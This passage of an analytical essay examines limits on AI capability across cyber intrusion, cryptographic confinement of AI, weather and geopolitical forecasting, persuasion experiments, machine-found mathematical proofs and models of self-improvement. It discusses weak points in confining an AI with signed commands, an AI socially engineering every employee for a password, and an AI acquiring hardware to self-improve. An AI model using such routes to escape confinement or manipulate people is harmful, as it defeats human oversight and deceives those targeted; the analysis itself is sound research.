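Ten times more compute thus took a model noticeably further into the network, while in key search it adds just over three bits to the length of key that can be searched. But the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the institute said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. In a second test, on a simulated industrial control system, the models in the earlier comparison completed at most three of seven steps.

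### A box made of hard problems

Adams proposes to confine AI with obstacles like those cryptographers build. He writes that most serious people are not worried that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete, and the evidence so far supports him for symmetric ciphers. A machine with every chip on Earth could not decrypt a well-encrypted backup by brute force. It also could not forge a sound digital signature, so a laboratory could set its equipment to reject any order that a staff member has not signed.

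The plan's weak points lie outside the signature. The equipment's software may contain a flaw, and the member of staff keeps the signing key on a computer and can make mistakes. An AI also has to read data to do useful work with it, so somebody must decrypt the data first. Adams concedes that he has no complete scheme for using cryptography to make AI safe. His argument also relies on NP-hardness, which did not prevent the knapsack cipher from being broken.

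Gwern's argument also has a gap. Getting around encryption takes work for each target, while weak encryption would let one organisation read everyone's traffic at once. The agency's long list of methods is partly evidence that good ciphers forced it to use more laborious ones. However, if AI greatly reduces the work each intrusion takes, an attacker can attack many more targets without breaking any ciphers.

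### What defenders gain, and how fast

Defenders can use the same models. A software company can search its own code for flaws before release, using source code that an attacker may not have. Cipher designers can test a proposal before anyone depends on it, as happened with HAWK. AI also helps build new schemes. In July 2026, two teams solved the same open problem about encryption that prevents an eavesdropper from copying a message. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* says both teams credited the central idea to the same AI model.

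An attacker can use a new weakness the day it is discovered, but defenders move more slowly because they have to replace software on millions of devices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. The review group recommends continuing this migration and, where possible, combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that a single new attack can't break both.

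Secretly breaking a widely used cipher could be worth far more than finding a better delivery route or chip layout. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read much of Germany's Enigma traffic, and the advantage lasted because the Germans kept trusting the machine. A government or company that secretly found a fast way to break RSA could read messages and forge software updates until somebody noticed. Its rivals could then switch to another cipher, but they could not protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded.

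## Forecasting and persuasion: limits set by missing information

The Enigma codebreakers recovered information that already existed in German messages, but planners often need facts that nobody has recorded. Next month's weather depends partly on air movements that no instrument has measured, and an election depends on voters who have not yet made up their minds. A machine may fail to predict such things because it lacks these facts, even if the problem is not hard in the sense of complexity theory.

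### How errors grow in a weather forecast

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It then uses the laws of physics to calculate what these values will be a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. The starting values are never exactly right. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in them grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season.

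Suppose the starting temperatures are wrong by 0.25°C on average, errors double every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8°C. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. In general:

useful days = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by one doubling time, which is two days here. A 30-day forecast would need ten halvings, which means starting values about a thousand times more accurate.

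Better measurements probably improve forecasts of the real atmosphere less than this. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as a single storm cloud, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the larger scales. More accurate measurements leave errors only in smaller features, where they grow faster. The last column of the table assumes that each halving of the error adds only half as much forecast time as the one before.

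| Initial error | Useful days if errors always double in two days | Useful days if smaller errors grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25°C | 10 | 10 |
| 0.125°C | 12 | 12 |
| 0.0625°C | 14 | 13 |
| 0.03125°C | 16 | 13.5 |
| 0.00024°C | 30 | Just under 14 |

In the last column, only a perfect measurement can extend the forecast beyond 14 days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and most put the limit for day-to-day weather at roughly two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace that figure to a 1966 study and cite later simulations that put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

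### What exponentially more compute bought

Weather services have still gained a great deal from faster computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected data on performance and the computing power used to achieve it in five fields, then fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times more compute | Share of variation in performance that compute explains |
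|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In every field, steady gains took exponentially growing compute. The US weather agency's computing power grew almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At the fitted rate, removing one more degree would take about a thousand times more compute. One reason is that a finer grid takes more computation, since halving every side of each grid box makes eight times as many boxes.

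These figures probably overstate the effect of compute. Satellites, algorithms and computers all improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to compute alone includes the effects of the others. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields routinely run experiments which prove that extra compute helps, but that doesn't establish how much it helps. They themselves cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 computer. The protein result rests on five programs, two of them versions of AlphaFold, whose success owed much to a better method. The oil result comes from one company, because the data for three others were too sparse or unreliable.

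### Weather models that learn from the past

Since 2022, several programs have learned to forecast from past weather without solving the physical equations. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as input. Such models train on about 40 years of global weather records.

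GraphCast's developers reported in 2023 that it beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leading physical model, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU. ECMWF has run its own learned model since February 2025. ECMWF said the model was up to 20% more accurate than physical models on some measures and used about a thousand times less energy per forecast.

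Older estimates had made this look impossible. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that forecasting from past data alone would need 10³⁰ years of records. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks don't need a near-identical day, because they learn patterns that carry over from one day or region to another. Like Levinthal's calculation for proteins, the estimate measured the difficulty of one method, not of the problem itself.

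Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that leaving out detail can help. Pangu-Weather, a learned model from the Chinese company Huawei, comes in four versions that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0 days, although the 1-hour version took 24 times as many steps. Part of the decline may come from the model's errors accumulating over more steps. But the researchers found a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical atmosphere, where they trained 12 networks of the same design. The network given every variable at every time step made errors about seven times larger than the one given only the large, slow variables. They argue that a coarse model learns the average effect of small features without inheriting the rapid growth of errors in them.

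Learned models take little computing to run, but they depend on earlier computing by physical models. ECMWF used a physical model to turn scattered observations into the complete records that learned models train on, and physical models usually supply the starting state for each new forecast too. Learned models are also weaker at forecasting events with few precedents. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which physical models were better at forecasting record-breaking extremes, which are often the most important events to forecast.

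### A month ahead, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim, of the University of Washington, used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit itself. They proceeded as follows:

1. Start GraphCast from the recorded weather on some day in 2020 and let it forecast.
2. Compare the forecast with the weather that actually followed.
3. Calculate which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and make them.
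4. Repeat many times, gradually extending the forecast.

Across 732 starting times, the adjusted states cut the average ten-day forecast error by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in weather measurements, so the adjusted states could be closer to the truth than the official ones.

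Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it is predicting. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, reported that experts were cautious for this and other reasons. The changes may also compensate for errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

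Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes this worry more serious. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. A correction of about 90,000 numbers reduced the error at ten days about as much as adjusting the 10.8 million numbers in the starting state. If either change works equally well, a good fit does not show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. In another experiment, they gave GraphCast a separate correction for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error even further. But a method with that much freedom may only be fitting the quirks of one stretch of weather. They write that this possibility makes them less certain that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit.

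They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The resulting states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21% on average over ten days, compared with 14% without the rule, so some of the correction probably reflects better knowledge of the atmosphere. This is a good reason to look for better ways of estimating current weather, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast the weather a month ahead.

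Better observations can matter more than better calculation. In June 1944 Allied forecasters had weather reports from the Atlantic and predicted a short break in the storms for 6 June, the day of the Normandy landings. German forecasters had far fewer of these reports. Their commanders thought a landing unlikely in stormy weather, and Field Marshal Rommel, who led the defending army group, had gone home.

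### Two arguments about human affairs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply a similar idea to politics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people are already close to the best possible performance at some tasks, because the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at two of these tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests.

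Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then both at Harvard University, made a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They suggest that extra information processing helps less as the time horizon gets longer. A faster computer can help a company react to today's prices, but it helps much less in predicting the next decade, because events nobody could foresee will matter more than its calculations. They note that chief executives and political leaders tend to be clever but not exceptionally so, which suggests that raw intelligence does not decide long contests. On this view, people who use AI for short tasks could compete with an AI that plans for the long term.

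A standard measure of forecasts, the Brier score, helps to separate chance from poor judgement. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, an event has probability *p*, and the forecaster says *q*. The expected score is

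*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

If *p* is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6, the score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Better reasoning can shrink only the second term, so even perfect reasoning would remove just 0.01. If a well-placed source then reveals facts that raise the probability to 0.95, the first term drops from 0.21 to about 0.05. Nobody knows *p* for a single event, so researchers can't calculate how much room for improvement remains, as they can for a delivery route. They can only see whether someone does better than the best forecasters so far.

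### AI wins a forecasting tournament

Skilled human forecasters can predict much further ahead than ordinary ones. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of "superforecasters", people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. They predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. This suggests that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit of what can be predicted.

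AI caught up with superforecasters during 2026. In February the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, but projected that the models might overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth.

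The winning systems were specialised forecasting programs. Startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen build programs in which several language models investigate parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can test these programs on past events by giving them only the information available at the time, which is impossible with a person who remembers what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are only about six months behind these systems.

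Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. These facts were public, but few forecasters would have spent the time to find them. Compute can reduce the formula's first term when the missing information exists but is tedious to collect, but not when the information doesn't exist yet.

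He also warns that tournament wins are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. The September ranking shows who was ahead, but not by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because the evidence shows AI matching or slightly leading individuals, and they had teams in mind. But the speed of the change counts against their explanation. If human forecasters had been near a limit, AI's progress should have slowed as it approached their level. A clear and growing AI lead over the best teams in 2027 would refute the prediction.

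Betting results are more dramatic and harder to interpret. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. This was almost 16 doublings and the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but the best results among very many traders always include some luck. FutureSearch's portfolio, which started at $100,000, gained 6% between June and September. A founder claims in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* to be beating the stock market by 25%, though the blog's author notes that this could be luck.

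If these profits are real, an AI made them by finding other traders' mistakes. Such mistakes should become rarer as more people use the same tools. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen predicts that AI systems will soon dominate such markets, leaving little profit for ordinary investors. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy these tools, and Mantic has done work for the British government.

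### From a forecast to a decision

Someone who wants power needs to know what effect their actions would have, and a good forecast may not show that. Suppose an AI predicts that a country that moves troops to its border will probably go to war. The forecast may be excellent, because countries often move troops when war is already close. But the country's president can't learn from it whether moving troops would cause a war or prevent one.

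About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters. Even a correct answer to a conditional question may not show whether X causes Y, as in the example of the troops.

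Barak and Edelman's argument is about long horizons, which tournaments barely test because most of their questions resolve within months. FutureSearch's program gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Nobody will be able to score that forecast for years, so the program's developers can't learn much from it. A strategist planning over decades has the same difficulty, and rivals who change their plans in response make it worse. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore plausible but largely untested. It is also compatible with a large advantage in short tasks, and a leader who wins many short contests in a row may not need a long plan.

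### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Persuasion could also help an AI by letting it influence people's decisions instead of only predicting them. The largest test against skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations involving 6,923 people.

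In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of persuader they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers used leading commercial models as the AI persuaders and instructed them to rely on information.

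The human persuaders were experienced and had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
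|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The AI's lead over them had been 6.0 points before coaching. Both that figure and the lead after coaching compare the debaters with the AI in the second experiment. The debaters' improvement was too small to rule out chance. No one in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

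A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

### Where the advantage comes from

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

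Across the groups, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added roughly the same amount. Persuasion rose 4.2 points between 12 and 37 claims (about 1.6 doublings), or about 2.6 points per doubling. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and participants rarely noticed the difference.

There is limited room for further gains from making more claims. An AI that sends six or seven messages of 294 words gives its partner about 1,900 words to read. Reading them takes about eight minutes of a 14-minute conversation at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. More processors could produce twice as many claims, but few people would read them, so an AI would have to choose its claims better to become much more persuasive.

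Earlier work on model size also found diminishing returns. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested single political messages from 24 language models of very different sizes on almost 26,000 participants. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and most of the difference came from whether a model wrote coherently and stayed on topic. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, found that making a model ten times larger increased its persuasive effect by about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to use more information, often had a larger effect but also tended to make it less accurate.

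### How far a persuasive machine can reach

Most of the persuasive effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

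A rough calculation shows how 1.9 points could affect a close election. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes, so 5,890 people could have reversed the result by switching sides. If we generously assume that a lasting shift of 1.9 points on the scale means that 1.9% of people change their vote, an AI would have to hold such conversations with about 310,000 people, or 6% of those who voted. It could easily produce that much text, but getting that many people to chat about politics for a quarter of an hour would be much harder, since the participants in the experiments were paid to do so. The other campaign could also use an AI to persuade voters.

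The results contradict any general claim that AI can't beat trained people at persuasion. They do not test the narrower prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, because participants had much less to lose by supporting a policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus than they would by handing over their savings or breaking their employer's rules. The experiments also paired strangers in typed chats, which removed any advantage canvassers gain from meeting people face to face. A friend or family doctor might be harder for AI to beat.

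However, averages can understate the danger when persuading one person is enough. An election campaign has to persuade thousands of people, but someone who wants a password needs only one employee to reveal it. An AI can approach every employee of a company at once and adjust its story after each refusal, which would be absurdly expensive to do with people.

The companies that run popular chatbots can also reach people more easily. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to such systems every week, sometimes about politics. They warn that whoever decides which positions the models will argue for could gain influence, even if every campaign has equal access. Repeated conversations might also sustain an effect that would fade after one, though nobody has tested this yet. A rival with more processors but no users would lack that influence.

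## Mathematical proofs and AI research

A mathematician can check a proof as soon as it is written, and an AI researcher can often test an idea by training a model and measuring the result, whereas a strategist who plans for the next decade may wait years to learn whether the plan was good. Quick checks let a machine try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Mathematics and AI research also matter most to the claim that AI could improve itself, because AI research consists largely of mathematics, code and experiments.

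### Gödel's letter

In a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how many steps a machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Trying every string of symbols takes exponential time, but Gödel thought a better method might need only about *n* or *n*² steps. In that case, he wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

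Gödel's problem turned out to be NP-complete, for two reasons:

1. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. The problem is therefore in NP.
2. We can turn any 3-SAT formula into the statement "some setting of the variables satisfies this formula". If the statement is true, it has a short proof, which gives the setting and works through the clauses. If it is false, a sound system contains no proof of it. A fast way to tell whether a short proof exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

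No fast method can find every short proof unless P = NP. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that, without a limit on proof length, no program can even decide for every statement whether it has a proof.

As with delivery routes, these results concern the worst case. The questions mathematicians care about usually connect to existing theory, which gives a person or a program somewhere to start.

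### What AI has proved, and at what cost

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains difficult mathematical problems with known answers. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the same tier. Epoch had corrected the tier between the two results and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Known answers make grading easy, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument, and somebody had already solved every problem in the set.

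In a harder test, Epoch also tried AI on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each. The AI solved two. If every attempt used its full $300, each solution cost an average of $10,200. Further attempts reportedly raised the total to five, at a combined cost of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution.

OpenAI's own figures look much better. In August 2026 it published ten new mathematical results, some on Erdős problems, with Lean proofs that anyone can check. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, OpenAI put the cost of searching for the solutions at roughly $2,000. If that covers all ten, each cost about $200. OpenAI used different problems and models from Epoch's, and it may have left out the cost of problems it failed to solve.

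OpenAI's most expensive known attempt concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a quantity such as speed grows without limit. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work in September 2026, at a cost of "millions of dollars", and announced a proof that singularities can form. The search reportedly took 88 hours, or about 100 years of machine time if all the agents worked throughout.

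Axios presented the proof as OpenAI's claim and mentioned no independent verification. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a proof for the forced problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force, so its presence is no reason to reject the proof, but the proof doesn't settle the version without a force.

### The Riemann hypothesis

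On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge released only Lean code, not an ordinary paper.

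The next day the people who develop and use Lean certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
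4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs accepted the proof, including two that come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge and Claude found the proof in around six weeks, and one program checked its 17,374,215 lines in about three minutes and another in about 28. Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it, since Alpöge admits that it uses methods outside his expertise.

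unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. I would still treat the theorem as proved, because the remaining steps have more to do with awarding the prize and explaining the proof than with checking its logic.

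Few people expected this so soon. The newsletter thezvi reports that just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and that 35 days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050."

### Better models or more attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability *p* of finding a proof. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

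1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, at least one of 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance that any of them succeeds is one in 100,000, and an even chance would take about 700 million attempts. A better model that raised *p* from a billionth to a thousandth would help about as much as making a million times more attempts. Without an automatic checker, though, somebody would have to read thousands of wrong proofs to find a correct one.

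One result suggests the model's quality can matter much more than the number of attempts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* says independent mathematicians checked the proof, and that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, later reproduced the result in eight attempts. A model of this quality didn't need thousands of agents, unless GPT-5.5 Pro's training data included some of the published solution.

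The Navier–Stokes result is harder to interpret because OpenAI used both a new model, which it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and 10,000 agents. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give Astra 10,000 agents or give the new model only a hundred. Even less is known about the Riemann proof. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't specify which Claude version Alpöge used. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, but page count is a poor measure of compute.

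People and earlier discoveries also contributed. Alpöge chose the direction of his search, and his timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related questions, publicly asked whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from their work. OpenAI denied using their data for the proof but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared different.

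I suspect better models explain most of the progress since 2025. Laboratories could already run thousands of attempts then, and no such proofs appeared. But compute also contributed, because training better models takes a great deal of it.

Unpublished failures make the record look better than it is. OpenAI tried its new model on several Millennium problems, and Axios reports a solution to one. We can't estimate the chance of success on the next problem from a list of solved ones, so Epoch's less impressive figure of two out of 68 is more informative than any of the famous proofs.

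A proof also gives its owner little direct advantage. OpenAI spent more on the Navier–Stokes problem than the prize is worth, and said it would not claim the money. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical application, and once a proof is public, rivals can use it too. A secret proof would give its owner a direct advantage if it led to a fast attack on a common cipher. The main value for the companies may be evidence that their models can do difficult research, including research on AI.

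### Naam's model of self-improvement

In two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, Ramez Naam modeled self-improving AI by measuring intelligence as the ability to do AI research. He supposes, as an example, that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work. If the whole team that built an AI has intelligence 1 and the AI has intelligence 2, the AI can do two units of work in the time the team needs for one. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is only about 70% of the AI's own intelligence, so Naam concludes that its self-improvement would not run away.

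This calculation is inconsistent. It assumes that one unit of work produces a mind of intelligence 1, although the team has just built one of intelligence 2. A chart in Naam's second post, by his reader Paul Baumbart, makes a more sensible assumption, which is that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If each mind does work in proportion to its intelligence and has the same amount of time, the rule for the next generation depends on how the cost of design grows:

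- With linear cost, next = 2 × present.
- With square cost, next² = 2² × present, so next = 2 × √present.
- With exponential cost, e^next = e² × present, so next = 2 + ln(present).

| Generation | Linear cost | Square cost | Exponential cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 4 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| Third AI | 8 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Fourth AI | 16 | 3.67 | 3.10 |
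| Fifth AI | 32 | 3.83 | 3.13 |
| Limit | None | 4 | 3.15 |

If the work needed to build an AI grows with the square of its capability, the second AI is 41% more capable than the first, rather than 30% less. But Naam's main point still holds, because each improvement is smaller than the last and capability levels off at four times that of the team.

The level it reaches depends heavily on how fast the difficulty grows. If the difficulty grows as *N*³, the limit is 2.8 times the team's ability. The limit is 8 times for *N*^1.5 and 2,048 times for *N*^1.1. A system 2,048 times better at research than the team would change the world even if it could improve no further. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied to Naam that the question depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely, and nobody knows this exponent precisely either.

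### Copying and growing inputs

The first of Gwern's two main objections in *Complexity no Bar to AI* is that an AI could copy itself, which produces an equally capable successor with almost no effort. The successor therefore never has to be worse, however hard successors are to design. But copying alone doesn't prevent progress from levelling off. A thousand copies can do up to a thousand times as much work, but only if they have enough chips and the work can be divided well among them. Research often can't be, because the choice of one experiment depends on the result of the last.

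The second objection is that Naam's model holds the amount of computation fixed. Gwern points out that an AI that needs more computation could acquire more hardware, which changes the result. Suppose the computation available doubles with each generation. If the computation required grows quadratically, the sequence becomes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, as it was with linear growth. If it grows exponentially, the sequence becomes 1, 2, 3.4, 4.6, 5.6, 6.5, which rises slowly but doesn't level off.

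Genewein and colleagues estimate that inputs are currently growing tenfold a year. Part of that growth comes from better algorithms, which are a product of the research that the model is meant to explain. Without them, inputs grow by a factor of about 3.75 a year. Rising investment in hardware contributes a factor of 2.5 to this, and it can't keep rising at that rate for long. Starting from $100 billion a year, investment would reach about $950 trillion a year after ten years, several times the output of the world economy. Once investment growth slows, growth in computation would depend on cheaper hardware and a growing economy, so chip factories and power stations could limit how fast computation grows.

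Gwern also objects that Naam sets the wrong test. Self-improvement doesn't have to continue forever to matter, as long as it stops well above human ability. This is right, but the important question is then how high the limit is, which Gwern's essay doesn't estimate.

### Measuring the feedback

Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the code for training a small AI model. The best speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. As in proof search, a program can check each attempt, here by timing the new code and immediately rejecting anything slower. But the result doesn't imply that Anthropic can train its largest models 52 times faster, because its engineers have already worked hard to speed up the code for those models.

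Broader measurements in September 2026 showed more modest results. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research pace, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger.

Suppose each unit of progress that people make leads to *r* further units through better AI, each of which leads to *r* more. The total is

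1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 1, the progress sustains itself and the sum has no limit. If Naam's estimate means that *r* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, AI adds 11% to 25% to the progress people make.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam cited OpenAI data showing that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and saw no sign that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, and estimate that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. This supports the assumption in Naam's old model that costs rise faster than ability.

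More recent evidence favours the other side. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic acknowledged in November that its progress could be twice as fast as in 2024–2025. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

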